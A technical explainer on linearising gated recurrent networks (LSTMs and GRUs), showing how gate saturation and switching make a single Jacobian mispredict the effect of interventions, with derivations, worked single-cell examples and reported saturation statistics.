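# Gate saturation and switching in recurrent networks: when one linear approximation mispredicts an intervention

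## Gated recurrent networks and the linear approximation of their dynamics

A recurrent neural network processes a sequence one item at a time and carries a vector, the hidden state, from each step to the next. The new hidden state is $h_t = F(h_{t-1}, x_t)$, where $h_{t-1}$ is the previous hidden state and $x_t$ is the current input, such as a word, a character or a sensor reading. Training sets the parameters of $F$, and the network then applies the same $F$ at every step, which makes it a dynamical system. Because $F$ is nonlinear, in general the only way to find out where a state leads is to run the network.

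Linear systems are much easier to analyse because the matrix that maps each state to the next is enough to work out which changes die away, how fast, and which persist. So people who want to predict the effect of an intervention (a deliberate change to a state, gate or input, followed by a rerun) often replace $F$ with the linear system that fits it best around one operating point, and use that system for every step. We call this a single linearisation.

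The most widely used recurrent networks contain gates, numbers usually between 0 and 1 that multiply other signals. The network recomputes every gate at every step, but a linear approximation computed at one point has that point's gate values built into it, so it may be inaccurate when the gates change.

### The LSTM and GRU updates

The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, which Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 1997, carries two vectors: the hidden state $h$ and a cell state $c$, which acts as the longer-term store. One step looks like this:

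$$
\begin{aligned}
f_t &= \sigma(W_f x_t + U_f h_{t-1} + b_f) && \text{forget gate}\\
i_t &= \sigma(W_i x_t + U_i h_{t-1} + b_i) && \text{input gate}\\
o_t &= \sigma(W_o x_t + U_o h_{t-1} + b_o) && \text{output gate}\\
g_t &= \tanh(W_g x_t + U_g h_{t-1} + b_g) && \text{new content}\\
c_t &= f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot g_t\\
h_t &= o_t \odot \tanh(c_t)
\end{aligned}
$$

The matrices $W$ and $U$ and the bias vectors $b$ are learned in training, $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid $\sigma(a) = 1/(1+e^{-a})$. The forget gate sets how much of each entry of the old cell state is kept, the input gate sets how much new content is added, and the output gate sets how much of the cell state passes to the hidden state. An entry of the cell state keeps its value while $f = 1$ and $i = 0$, and the new content replaces it in one step when $f = 0$ and $i = 1$. *Visualizing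 and Understanding Recurrent Networks* (Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei, 2015) uses this form without the biases. The LSTM in *Empirical Evaluation of Gated Recurrent Neural Networks on Sequence Modeling* (Chung, Gulcehre and colleagues, 2014) has extra terms that make the gates also depend directly on the cell state. Linear analysis works the same way for both versions.

The gated recurrent unit, or GRU, is a simpler design with no separate cell:

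$$
\begin{aligned}
r_t &= \sigma(W_r x_t + U_r h_{t-1} + b_r) && \text{reset gate}\\
z_t &= \sigma(W_z x_t + U_z h_{t-1} + b_z) && \text{update gate}\\
\tilde h_t &= \tanh(W x_t + U(r_t \odot h_{t-1}) + b) && \text{candidate}\\
h_t &= (1 - z_t) \odot h_{t-1} + z_t \odot \tilde h_t
\end{aligned}
$$

When the reset gate is near 0, the old state drops out of the candidate, which then depends only on the input. The update gate $z$ interpolates each entry of the state between its old value and the candidate. Throughout, $z = 1$ means overwrite and $z = 0$ means keep. *Learning Phrase Representations using RNN Encoder–Decoder for Statistical Machine Translation* (Cho, van Merriënboer and colleagues, 2014), which introduced the unit, uses the opposite convention, with $z$ multiplying the old state. The Chung paper, which appeared the same year and shares three of its authors, uses the convention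 adopted here. Both conventions are still in use, so a report that "the update gate was near 1" can't be interpreted without the equation.

Changes spread differently in LSTMs and GRUs because an LSTM can keep all of its old content while adding new content, since $f$ and $i$ are separate. A GRU can add the candidate to an entry only by reducing the weight on the old value by the same amount.

All of these gates use the sigmoid, which is steep in the middle and nearly flat at both ends. Tanh has a similar shape but ranges from −1 to 1.

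| Input $a$ | $\sigma(a)$ | Slope of $\sigma$ | $\tanh(a)$ | Slope of $\tanh$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.018 | 0.018 | −0.999 | 0.001 |
| −2 | 0.119 | 0.105 | −0.964 | 0.071 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.105 | 0.964 | 0.071 |
| 4 | 0.982 | 0.018 | 0.999 | 0.001 |

Raising the sigmoid's input from 0 to 1 increases the gate from 0.50 to 0.73, while raising it from 4 to 5 increases the gate by only about 0.01. A gate is saturated when it is on one of the sigmoid's flat ends, usually defined as below 0.1 or above 0.9. Karpathy and colleagues used these cut-offs to measure how often gates saturate in trained networks.

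### Jacobians and fixed points

The linear system comes from a first-order Taylor expansion, the many-variable version of replacing a curve with its tangent. Pick an operating point $(h^*, x^*)$. For a small change $\delta$ in the state and a small change $\epsilon$ in the input,

$$F(h^* + \delta,\; x^* + \epsilon) \;\approx\; F(h^*, x^*) + J\,\delta + J^{\text{inp}}\,\epsilon .$$

The recurrent Jacobian $J$ is the matrix whose entry $J_{ij}$ is the derivative of the $i$-th entry of the next state with respect to the $j$-th entry of the current state. The input Jacobian $J^{\text{inp}}$ contains the derivatives of the next state with respect to the input. Both depend on the point at which they are evaluated.

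The full state of an LSTM is the pair $(c, h)$, so with $n$ units its Jacobian is a $2n \times 2n$ matrix. *Prediction of chaotic dynamics from data* (2026) gives its four blocks: cell to cell, hidden to cell, cell to hidden and hidden to hidden. Using only the hidden-to-hidden block would leave out the cell state, which is the LSTM's main route for carrying information across many time steps.

The operating point is usually a fixed point, a state that the update leaves unchanged under a constant input: $h^* = F(h^*, x^*)$. The constant term in the expansion cancels there, and with the input held at $x^*$, each step of the linear approximation multiplies the displacement from the fixed point by $J$.

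Stable fixed points are easy to find, since one can run the network until it settles. That misses the saddle points, which attract along some directions and repel along others, and which often sit on the border between two outcomes. Sussillo and Barak (2012), in *Opening the Black Box*, proposed a search that finds every kind. They wrote it for networks in continuous time, where the quantity to minimise is half the squared speed of the state. For a network that moves in steps, it is half the squared change:

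$$q(h) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert F(h, x^*) - h \rVert^2 .$$

This quantity is zero only at fixed points. A minimiser started from one state can get stuck or find only one fixed point, so they ran it many times, starting from states the network had visited while doing its task. In one test, they trained a 1,000-unit network to remember three bits, each of which an input pulse could flip. The search found 26 fixed points from 600 starting states. Eight were stable, one for each combination of the three bits. Two had four unstable directions, and the rest were saddles with one unstable direction. As they made the input pulse stronger, the network's state passed closer and closer to a saddle until it switched to the new memory, which is fairly good evidence that the saddles help it switch between memories.

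The search also finds slow points, where $q$ is small but not zero. Sussillo and Barak argued that the dynamics can be linearized around these points too, as long as the linear term of the expansion is larger than both the leftover drift and the second-order term.

The method has changed little since. In *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem*, Sanchez-Karhunen, Quesada-Moreno and Gutiérrez-Naranjo (2026) applied it to networks that sort spoken-assistant requests into seven types. They started the search from over 25,000 visited states and accepted points with $q$ below $10^{-8}$. A GRU with 10 units had five stable points and seven saddles. Even a small gated network can therefore have twelve candidate operating points, each with its own $J$, and the search does not determine which one to use for a given state. In *Reverse engineering recurrent neural networks with Jacobian switching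 linear dynamical systems*, Smith, Linderman and Sussillo (2021) list this ambiguity among the method's main drawbacks.

### What one Jacobian predicts

Suppose someone adds a small vector $d$ to the hidden state and lets the network run on with the same inputs as before. There are now two runs, and the quantity of interest is the gap between them. After one step, by the Taylor expansion, the gap is about $J_1 d$, where $J_1$ is the Jacobian at the point the undisturbed run had reached. After two steps it is about $J_2 J_1 d$, and after $k$ steps

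$$\delta_k \approx J_k \cdots J_2 J_1\, d .$$

This is step-by-step linearisation, and it requires a new Jacobian at every step of the undisturbed run. A single linearisation assumes that all of these matrices are the same matrix $J$:

$$\delta_k \approx J^k d .$$

The same approximation applies to changes to an input, with one extra factor, $J^{\text{inp}}$. *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics* (Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues, 2019) estimates the effect of a word $x$ on the state $k$ steps later as $J^k J^{\text{inp}} x$. In this approximation the contributions of the words add up, so no word can change another word's effect.

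The attraction of $J^k$ is that eigenvalues make it readable. An eigenvector of $J$ is a direction that $J$ only rescales, and its eigenvalue $\lambda$ is the scaling factor. If $J$ has a full set of eigenvectors,

$$J^k d = \sum_a \lambda_a^k \, r_a \,(\ell_a^{\top} d),$$

where $r_a$ are the eigenvectors (the right eigenvectors, strictly) and $\ell_a^\top$ are the rows of the inverse of the matrix whose columns are the $r_a$. The number $\ell_a^\top d$ is how much of the intervention lands in mode $a$. The vector $r_a$ is the direction in which that part shows up, and $\lambda_a^k$ is what remains of it after $k$ steps. If $|\lambda_a| < 1$ it shrinks, if $|\lambda_a| > 1$ it grows, and a complex eigenvalue adds rotation.

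To turn an eigenvalue into a time, Maheswaranathan and colleagues match $|\lambda|^t$ to an exponential decay $e^{-t/\tau}$. Solving for $\tau$ gives

$$\tau = \left|\frac{1}{\ln|\lambda|}\right| ,$$

the number of steps after which about 37% of a decaying change remains. An eigenvalue of 0.5 has a time constant of 1.4 steps, 0.9 gives 9.5 steps, 0.99 gives 99.5 and 0.999 gives nearly 1,000. The scale gets very touchy near 1. After 100 steps, a mode with eigenvalue 0.99 retains 37% of a change and one with 0.999 retains 90%, so an error in the second or third decimal place of $\lambda$ can ruin a long forecast.

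Eigenvalues are also a poor guide to the first few steps. Take

$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 3 \\ 0 & 0.4 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad d = \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The length of $d$ goes from 1 to 3.0, then 2.7, 1.8, 1.1 and 0.6, even though both eigenvalues are at most 0.5, which would suggest that $d$ is mostly gone in two steps. This happens because the eigenvectors of this matrix are far from perpendicular (such a matrix is called non-normal), so a change can pass from one direction to another and be amplified on the way. Trained networks also amplify changes like this. *Riding the Fixed-Point Curve* (Hannagan, 2026) studied the Continuous Thought Machine, a recurrent image classifier that updates its state for 50 internal steps per picture. With the model's memory of earlier steps frozen, the largest eigenvalue magnitude at its fixed points had a median of 0.15, which corresponds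 to a time constant of about half a step. Yet the largest factor by which $J$ could stretch a vector in one step had a median of 3.2 and a maximum of 74. The product $J^k d$ includes this amplification, which is a reason to compute it in full rather than quote only the eigenvalues.

### The reach of the Hartman-Grobman theorem

The usual justification for linearising at a fixed point is the Hartman-Grobman theorem, which David Grobman and Philip Hartman proved independently around 1960. It applies to hyperbolic fixed points, where no eigenvalue of $J$ has magnitude 1. In some neighbourhood of such a point, a continuous, reversible change of coordinates turns the nonlinear map into its linear part. As *A generalized Grobman-Hartman theorem* (2020) states it, the classical version also requires the map itself to be smoothly invertible, and a trained network's update may not be.

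This guarantee is limited because the change of coordinates can stretch distances almost arbitrarily. Near hyperbolic fixed points, equivalence depends only on how many directions shrink, how many grow and whether the maps preserve orientation (*Hyperbolic Dynamical Systems*, 2008). For example, halving a number at each step is equivalent to multiplying it by 0.99 at each step, although a change disappears within a few steps in the first system and takes hundreds in the second. So the theorem supports a claim like "this is a saddle with one unstable direction", but not a particular value of $J^k d$.

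The numerical accuracy of the linear approximation comes from the Taylor expansion, so it depends on the size of the intervention. Doubling the intervention $d$ doubles the linear term and quadruples the leading error. The range of usable intervention sizes varies between networks and can be surprisingly wide. Sussillo and Barak trained a network to produce sine waves at 51 different frequencies, and its oscillations ran far from the fixed points. The linear term was still at least twice the size of the quadratic term on all 51 trajectories, and the eigenvalues of the linear approximation gave the right frequencies.

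Changing inputs are a separate problem because the theorem is about one map applied repeatedly, and a network that receives a new input at each step applies a new map each time. In the sine-wave network, each fixed point existed only under its own constant input. In Hannagan's image model, the fixed point moves at every internal step because the memory changes, and the state is on average about seven times closer to the previous step's fixed point than to the current one. Something similar holds for selective state-space models such as Mamba, where the update is linear in the state but, as *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) notes, the transitions depend on the input.

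The theorem also leaves out marginally stable points, where some eigenvalue has magnitude 1. This omission matters because a network that has to hold a quantity in memory needs a direction along which changes barely decay, so training tends to push eigenvalues towards 1. Ideally the network would have a line attractor, a continuous line of fixed points along which the state can rest anywhere, but real networks only approximate one. *Gated recurrent units viewed through the lens of continuous time dynamical systems* (2019) shows a two-unit GRU with one true fixed point and a stretch of states that change so slowly that it behaves almost like a line attractor. Smith and colleagues acknowledge the theoretical gap and report that it has not seemed to cause major trouble in practice. That seems right for identifying a network's mechanism, but it is less reassuring for a numerical forecast over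 hundreds of steps, because a small change in an eigenvalue near 1 can greatly change the time constant.

In the simplest case, a single linearisation fails because a gate switches, even if the intervention is small and the fixed point is not marginal. Consider a single GRU unit whose update gate and candidate depend only on the input. Each step multiplies a change $d$ to its state by exactly $1 - z_t$. At an operating point where the gate's input is −4, the table above gives $z = 0.018$, so $J = 0.982$ and the linearisation predicts that 83% of $d$ will remain after ten steps. If one of those ten inputs instead drives the gate to +4, then $z = 0.982$ on that step, the unit overwrites almost all of its state, and only 1.5% of $d$ remains after the ten steps. The product of the ten separate Jacobians gives this result exactly, and $J^{10} d$ would also be exact if the gate had not moved. When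 does $J^k d$ match the behaviour of a trained network with hundreds of gates, only some of which move?

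## How gates enter the Jacobian and what saturation hides

A gate enters the Jacobian through its value, which multiplies whatever passes through it, and its slope, which determines how far the gate moves when the state changes. A linear approximation evaluates both at the operating point. At a saturated gate the slope is close to zero, so the approximation treats the gate as a constant, which works well until something moves the gate.

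### The Jacobian of an LSTM cell

The cell update is $c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot g_t$. The old cell state appears in it once, and the gates depend on the previous hidden state rather than on the cell directly, so

$$\frac{\partial c_t}{\partial c_{t-1}} = \operatorname{diag}(f_t).$$

The previous hidden state enters the forget gate, the input gate and the new content. The slope of a sigmoid with value $f$ is $f(1-f)$ and the slope of a tanh with value $g$ is $1-g^2$, so the product rule gives three terms:

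$$
K_t = \frac{\partial c_t}{\partial h_{t-1}} =
\underbrace{\operatorname{diag}\big(c_{t-1} \odot f_t \odot (1-f_t)\big)\,U_f}_{\text{forget gate moves}}
+ \underbrace{\operatorname{diag}\big(g_t \odot i_t \odot (1-i_t)\big)\,U_i}_{\text{input gate moves}}
+ \underbrace{\operatorname{diag}\big(i_t \odot (1-g_t^2)\big)\,U_g}_{\text{new content moves}} .
$$

*Learnability Window in Gated Recurrent Neural Networks* (Livi, 2025) derives the same terms and the two Jacobian blocks for the new hidden state. With $E_t = \operatorname{diag}(o_t \odot (1-\tanh^2 c_t))$, the blocks are $E_t \operatorname{diag}(f_t)$ for a change in the old cell and $E_t K_t + \operatorname{diag}(\tanh(c_t) \odot o_t \odot (1-o_t))\,U_o$ for a change in the old hidden state.

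A changed cell therefore moves the gates by way of the hidden state. If the change happens before the network computes $h_{t-1} = o_{t-1} \odot \tanh(c_{t-1})$, its full effect on the next cell state is

$$\frac{d c_t}{d c_{t-1}} = \operatorname{diag}(f_t) + K_t\,E_{t-1}.$$

If someone edits the cell state after the network has computed $h_{t-1}$, the next step's gates don't change, and the second term appears one step later. So "we added $d$ to the cell state" can describe two slightly different experiments, depending on whether the edit comes before or after the network computes $h_{t-1}$.

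Many accounts keep only the first term. *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026), a review, describes the cell Jacobian as dominated by the forget-gate values, so that a signal passes almost unchanged when they are near 1. This is a fair description if the weights are modest. But Kanuparthi, Arpit and colleagues (2018) point out in *h-detach* that everything routed through the hidden state scales with the weight matrices. Over many steps the product becomes a polynomial in those weights, which can far exceed the direct path's contribution. They trained a 128-unit LSTM to reproduce a sequence after a delay of 300 steps. Ordinary training reached about 82% validation accuracy at best. When they randomly blocked the gradient through the hidden state but left the cell path intact, accuracy reached 100%. This is evidence about training, but gradients travel through the same Jacobians as interventions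 do, so it is a reason to check the size of $K_t$ before dropping it.

### What saturation does to each term

The forget-gate and input-gate terms each contain a gate slope. At 0.9, the usual cut-off for calling a gate saturated, the slope is still 0.09, over a third of its maximum. *Fast Saturating Gate for Learning Long Time Scales with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ohno, Kanai and Ida, 2022) notes that the sigmoid's slope decays exponentially in the gate's input (its pre-activation), so beyond the cut-off each further unit of input divides the slope by roughly 2.7.

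The new-content term contains the input gate's value, not its slope, so it disappears when the gate is closed and passes at full strength when the gate is open. If the input gate is near 0 and the forget gate is saturated, all three terms are usually small and the cell's own dynamics reduce to multiplication by $f$. Grosse and Ba set the limiting case as an exercise in *CSC421/2516 Lecture 14*. When $f = 1$, $i = 0$ and the output gate is closed, the gradient for the memory cell passes through unmodified.

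The factor $E_{t-1}$ can also make the gates insensitive to the cell. When a cell's value is well above 1 in magnitude, $\tanh$ flattens and the hidden state barely responds to further changes in the cell. *Precision, Stability, and Generalization* (2024), a study of LSTMs that learn to count, finds that this helps the network, because a saturated hidden state makes the gates steadier and the count more consistent.

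Changes to the input work the same way. *Hyperpruning* (2025) writes out the LSTM's input Jacobian, which has the same three terms with the input weights $W$ in place of $U$. Suppose a cell is holding a value, with its forget gate at 0.999 and its input gate near 0. The linear approximation predicts that swapping the current word for any other word will barely change the cell. That's correct for most words, but a word that closes the forget gate erases the cell, and the Jacobian distinguishes that word from the others only by a small number that looks negligible.

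The gradient that trains a gate contains the same slope, so training has the same problem. In *Improving the Gating Mechanism of Recurrent Neural Networks*, Gu, Gulcehre and colleagues (2019) observe that long memory needs gates very near their limits, where learning through the gate effectively stops. In *The RNN Homunculus*, Fan, Manolache and van Gemert (2026) trained networks to compare two tokens at opposite ends of a sequence. When every training example had that full separation, GRUs and LSTMs fell to about 50% accuracy on long sequences, which is what a network gets by identifying the pair of possible labels and guessing between them. When a fifth of the examples had the two tokens close together near the end, accuracy on the long-range test stayed around 90% or higher. Fan and colleagues attribute the failures mainly to gradients decaying over the many steps back to an early gate,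 with saturation weakening them further.

The proposed repairs have opposite side effects on linear analysis. Gu and colleagues add a second gate that can push an effective forget gate to 0.99 while the underlying sigmoid is only at 0.9. With the second gate near 1, the effective gate's slope is 0.018, compared with 0.0099 for an ordinary sigmoid at 0.99, so a Jacobian retains slightly more information about the gate. Ohno and colleagues pass the gate's input through a hyperbolic sine before the sigmoid, which makes the gate saturate faster and, perhaps surprisingly, learn long time scales better. At an input of 4, their gate's slope is about $4 \times 10^{-11}$, so the gate is practically constant in a Jacobian taken there.

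### Four regimes of one cell

If the forget and input gates are both close to 0 or 1, one cell has four regimes.

| Regime | $f$ | $i$ | Next cell value | Fraction of a change in $c$ that survives | Fraction of a change in $g$ that enters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold | 1 | 0 | $c$ | 1 | 0 |
| Accumulate | 1 | 1 | $c + g$ | 1 | 1 |
| Overwrite | 0 | 1 | $g$ | 0 | 1 |
| Clear | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

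Each row is a different linear system that is accurate as long as the gate values don't change. A Jacobian computed in the hold regime gives the "hold" row almost perfectly but doesn't help find the other three.

Trained networks do use these settings. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018), in *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition*, trained 10-unit LSTMs to recognise strings of some number of a's followed by the same number of b's. In the trained networks, one cell counted up for each a and down for each b. Training strings had at most 100 of each letter, and the LSTM was accurate up to 256. Beyond that it failed because the gates were not fully saturated, so the steps up and down differed slightly in size (0.99 and 0.98, say) and the small errors accumulated.

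Counting is also a case where a single linearisation should do well. The a's and b's need different new content, +1 and −1, but both need $f = i = 1$. If we add 3 to the counter halfway through, the extra 3 should still be there at the end, whichever letters follow, and a Jacobian computed on any one letter predicts this. The linear model's accuracy depends on whether the gates move, and they can stay fixed even when the input changes at every step.

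A GRU has no accumulate regime because its update gate controls both how much of the old state is kept and how much of the candidate is written. It can clear an entry only by overwriting it with a candidate near 0. Weiss and colleagues trained a GRU on the same strings, and it began accepting strings with one b too many once there were more than 38 a's. They note that an LSTM also loses its one-cell counter if its gates are tied so that $i = 1 - f$.

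### Why the update gate drops out at a GRU fixed point

For the GRU, with $z = 1$ meaning overwrite, the Jacobian is

$$
J_t = \operatorname{diag}(1-z_t) + \operatorname{diag}\big((\tilde h_t - h_{t-1}) \odot z_t \odot (1-z_t)\big)\,U_z + \operatorname{diag}\big(z_t \odot (1-\tilde h_t^2)\big)\,U\,\big[\operatorname{diag}(r_t) + \operatorname{diag}(h_{t-1} \odot r_t \odot (1-r_t))\,U_r\big].
$$

The middle term is the only one that records how the update gate responds to the state. It contains the difference between candidate and state. At a fixed point $h^*$, the update equation gives

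$$h^* = (1-z)\odot h^* + z \odot \tilde h \quad\Longrightarrow\quad z \odot (\tilde h - h^*) = 0 .$$

A sigmoid never reaches exactly 0, so every entry of $z$ is positive and $\tilde h = h^*$. The middle term is then zero for any $U_z$, because the update gate mixes the old value with the candidate, and the proportions make no difference when the two are equal.

*Gating creates slow modes and controls phase-space complexity in GRUs and LSTMs* (Can, Krishnamurthy and Schwab, 2020) uses this cancellation to analyse randomly initialised GRUs. *Theory of gating in recurrent neural networks* (Krishnamurthy, Can and Schwab, 2021) describes the same cancellation in a related continuous-time model, where the corresponding term appears only when linearising around a changing state.

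The cancellation extends to the slow points that fixed-point searches also return. One step of the GRU moves the state by $h_t - h_{t-1} = z_t \odot (\tilde h_t - h_{t-1})$, and substituting this into the middle term turns it into

$$\operatorname{diag}\big((1-z_t)\odot(h_t - h_{t-1})\big)\,U_z .$$

The update-gate term is proportional to the network's next step. At the points that Sanchez-Karhunen and colleagues accepted, no entry of the state changes by more than about 0.00014 in a step, so this term is at most about 0.00014 times the weights in $U_z$. The standard procedure therefore selects the points where the Jacobian contains the least information about how the update gate will react.

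The gate's value still appears in $J$, where it sets how fast the state changes. For a single unit whose candidate has slope $s$ with respect to the state, $J = 1 - z(1-s)$. If $s = 0$, a gate at 0.018 gives $J = 0.982$ and a time constant of 55 steps, while a gate at 0.5 gives 1.4 steps. *Gated recurrent units viewed through the lens of continuous time dynamical systems* shows that for a single unit the update gate divides out of the fixed-point equation, so it does not affect where the fixed points are. The reset gate does shift the fixed points, and its slope remains in the last term of $J_t$.

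### Why the LSTM keeps its gate terms

An LSTM at a fixed point satisfies $(1-f)\odot c^* = i \odot g$, so what leaks out of each cell equals what comes in. Substituting this into the forget-gate and input-gate terms of $K$ gives

$$\operatorname{diag}(i \odot g)\,\big[\operatorname{diag}(f)\,U_f + \operatorname{diag}(1-i)\,U_i\big].$$

In general this is not zero. It is zero for a cell whose stored value is 0, because $i \odot g$ is then 0 too, and it can be zero by coincidence. It is also zero if the gates are tied so that $i = 1-f$. The two gates then have opposite pre-activations, so $U_i = -U_f$ and the terms in the bracket cancel, as in the GRU. Tying is a realistic option, since Gu and colleagues found that it made a negligible difference to performance in their experiments.

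This formula also shows that saturation does not always make the gate terms small. Suppose $i = g = 0.5$. With the forget gate at 0.5, the cell settles at 0.5 and the forget-gate term is 0.125 times $U_f$. With the forget gate at 0.99, the gate's slope falls to 0.0099, but the cell settles at 25, so the term is 0.2475 times $U_f$. The saturated gate contributes about twice as much as the half-open one because a small movement in the gate acts on a large stored value. In the hold regime, where $i$ is near 0, the whole expression is small. When Can and colleagues treat the forget gate as fully saturated in their theory of random LSTMs, they drop its slope, and their simulations show some growth in the largest eigenvalue that this approximation misses.

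### One cell, worked three ways

A single cell with no new content, $c' = f c$, shows how a linear prediction goes wrong. Let the gate's pre-activation be 4 on ordinary steps, giving $f = \sigma(4) = 0.982$, and −4 on a reset token, giving $f = \sigma(-4) = 0.018$.

(a) *The input contains a reset.* This is the GRU unit from the end of the previous section, written in LSTM notation. Over ten steps with one reset, the single linearisation predicts that 0.834 of a change to $c$ remains, but in the real cell only 0.0153 does. The product of the ten separate Jacobians gives the exact result for a change of any size. Fan and colleagues make the general point that the recurrent Jacobian is a diagonal matrix of gate values in simplified GRUs and LSTMs whose gates and candidates depend only on the input.

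Each reset that the single linearisation misses multiplies its error by $e^4$, or about 55, so with two resets the prediction is nearly 3,000 times too large. Even with one reset, linearising at the average gate value over the ten steps, 0.886, predicts that 30% of the change survives, which is about 19 times too much. Ohno and colleagues summarise a varying forget gate by its geometric mean, here 0.658, which is correct after ten steps by construction. But no constant gate value can reproduce both the slow decay before a reset and the sudden loss when it happens. If the reset comes at step 8, the cell still has 91% of the change after five steps, while the geometric mean predicts 12%.

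(b) *The intervention shifts the gate.* Here the undisturbed run has only ordinary steps, and the intervention lowers the gate's pre-activation by 8 on one of them, from 4 to −4, for example by editing the gate directly or replacing an ordinary token with a reset token. The slope at 4 is 0.0177, so the linear prediction is $0.982 - 8 \times 0.0177 = 0.841$, but the true gate value is 0.018. The linear model gets the direction right but captures only about 15% of the drop. It would need a shift of about −55 to predict the full drop.

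(c) *The state drives the gate.* If $f = \sigma(4 - 8c)$, the cell clears itself when its value gets too high. The derivative of $c\,\sigma(4-8c)$ is $f - 8c\,f(1-f)$. At the fixed point $c = 0$, the second term is zero, so the linearisation has $J = 0.982$ and omits the gate's dependence on $c$. This cell is also a one-unit GRU with a candidate of 0 and an update gate of $\sigma(8c-4)$, so it is a direct example of the cancellation at fixed points.

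| Change in $c$ | Predicted next value | True next value |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | −0.982 | −1.000 |
| 0.1 | 0.098 | 0.096 |
| 0.3 | 0.295 | 0.250 |
| 0.5 | 0.491 | 0.250 |
| 1 | 0.982 | 0.018 |

For a change of 0.1, the prediction is within about 2%. For a change of 1, it is too large by a factor of 55, and the cell ends up with less than it would after a change of 0.1. A negative change only opens the gate further, so the prediction for a change of −1 is also within about 2%. An analyst who tested this linear model only with negative interventions would conclude that it handles large changes well.

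Even the good result at −1 holds only for one step. The true gate there is 0.999994, and the linear model uses 0.982, an error of about 2%. This error compounds, so after 100 steps the model predicts that 16% of the change remains, when the cell still has 99.9% of it, about six times as much.

### Two kinds of failure

In (a), a single Jacobian fails because the run passes through more than one regime. The gates follow the same schedule with or without the intervention, so step-by-step linearisation can take that schedule from a recording of the undisturbed run.

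In (b) and (c), the intervention changes the regime. Every step of the undisturbed run has $f = 0.982$, so a step-by-step linearisation multiplies copies of the same Jacobian and makes the same wrong prediction as a single linearisation. More Jacobians from the undisturbed run can't correct this, because that run never enters the regime that the intervention leads to.

The same reset token can cause failure (a) if it appears in both runs and the analyst edits the cell state before it, or failure (b) if the analyst inserts the token. Real interventions can combine the two, for instance when someone replaces a word early in a passage that has several resets later.

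We can tell them apart by shrinking the intervention. In (a), the prediction is 55 times too large however small the change is. In (c), the overestimate falls from 96% for a change of 0.5 to 2% for 0.1 and 0.9% for 0.05. An error that persists at tiny interventions therefore suggests that the run crosses regimes, while one that fades suggests that the intervention moves the gates. Testing a linear model against very small perturbations is the natural way to check that the Jacobian code is correct, but it cannot reveal the failures in (b) and (c).

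### The second-order remainder

Taylor's theorem gives an exact expression for what the linear prediction leaves out. For a change $\delta$ from the operating point $h^*$, with the input fixed,

$$F(h^*+\delta) - F(h^*) - J\delta = \int_0^1 (1-s)\; D^2F(h^*+s\delta)[\delta,\delta]\; ds ,$$

where $D^2F$ is the array of second derivatives, applied twice to $\delta$. The length of this remainder is at most $\tfrac12 M \lVert\delta\rVert^2$, where $M$ is the largest size of $D^2F$ anywhere on the straight line from $h^*$ to $h^*+\delta$.

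A tiny second derivative at the operating point does not show that the linear model is safe for a large change. At a saturated gate, the slope and the second derivative are both tiny because the sigmoid is flat there. A large change moves the gate out of the flat part and across the steep middle, and the second derivative at the starting point gives almost no information about the sigmoid's shape along that path.

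In (c), the second derivative of $c\,\sigma(4-8c)$ is −0.28 at $c = 0$, so the estimated error for a change of 1 is about 0.14. The true error is 0.96, because the second derivative reaches about −5.5 near $c = 0.41$. Using −5.5 in the bound gives a maximum error of 2.8, which is correct but too loose to be useful for a cell that ends up between 0 and 1.

When a gate switches, the second derivative at the starting point understates the linear prediction's error more if the gate began deeper in saturation. If a gate has a pre-activation of 8, a shift of −16 takes it from almost fully open to almost fully closed. Linear extrapolation from the starting point gives a new gate value of 0.994. The second-order term puts the error of that prediction at about 0.04, but the actual error is 0.99. With a hard sigmoid, whose ends are exactly flat, both derivatives at the starting point would be zero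 and the gate would still switch.

A useful error bound has to depend on where the gate ends up. For positive $a$, the second derivative of the sigmoid is smaller in magnitude than $e^{-a}$. So if the pre-activation stays at or above some positive $m$ over the whole change, the error in the gate is at most $\tfrac12 e^{-m}$ times the square of the shift. When the pre-activation moves from 4 to 3, the bound is 0.025 and the actual error is 0.012. For an edit to the hidden state, computing the new pre-activations at the next step takes only one matrix multiplication by $U_f$, which is enough to check which gates will immediately leave the flat ends of the sigmoid.

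Later steps are harder to predict, because a change that is harmless at first can grow until it switches a gate. Grosse and Ba describe recurrent networks in terms of attractors, the states or sets of states towards which a network settles. A small push has no lasting effect when the network is well inside the region leading to one attractor, but at the border it determines where the network settles. Krishnamurthy and colleagues found random gated networks in which a stable fixed point, where every small change eventually dies out, coexists with long chaotic transients. *Reservoirs of Stability* (2011) reports an especially clear case in a simulated cortical circuit of spiking neurons, which has no LSTM-style gates. Infinitesimal perturbations died out, but removing a single spike could send the network onto a different course. The probability that two runs separated exponentially rose with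 the size $\varepsilon$ of the perturbation roughly as $1 - e^{-\varepsilon/\varepsilon_0}$, where $\varepsilon_0$ is a characteristic size that depends on the network. A Jacobian does not contain $\varepsilon_0$, because it describes only the behaviour as $\varepsilon$ goes to zero.

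## How often the gates of trained networks saturate

A single linearisation is accurate while the gates stay close to their values at the operating point, so its reliability depends on how the gates of trained networks behave on real data. In the best-known count of gate saturation, from 2015, Karpathy and colleagues trained networks to predict the next character in either *War and Peace* (about 3.3 million characters) or the Linux kernel source code (about 6.2 million). They then recorded the fraction of steps on test text on which each gate was below 0.1 and the fraction on which it was above 0.9.

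In a three-layer LSTM, the gates in the second and third layers were nearly binary. Several forget gates were above 0.9 almost all the time, so their cells acted as nearly perfect integrators. No forget gate was below 0.1 all the time, so no cell discarded its past at every step, and no output gate was always open or always closed. The gates in the first layer, by contrast, spent little time near 0 or 1. Karpathy and colleagues saw this difference in all of their models but could not explain it.

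In the first layer of a GRU, the update gates were rarely below 0.1 and the reset gates almost never above 0.9. The paper that reported these counts took them as a sign that the layer barely uses its previous state. The counts alone don't establish that, because an update gate that stays at 0.2 is never below 0.1 but still keeps 80% of the old value at each step.

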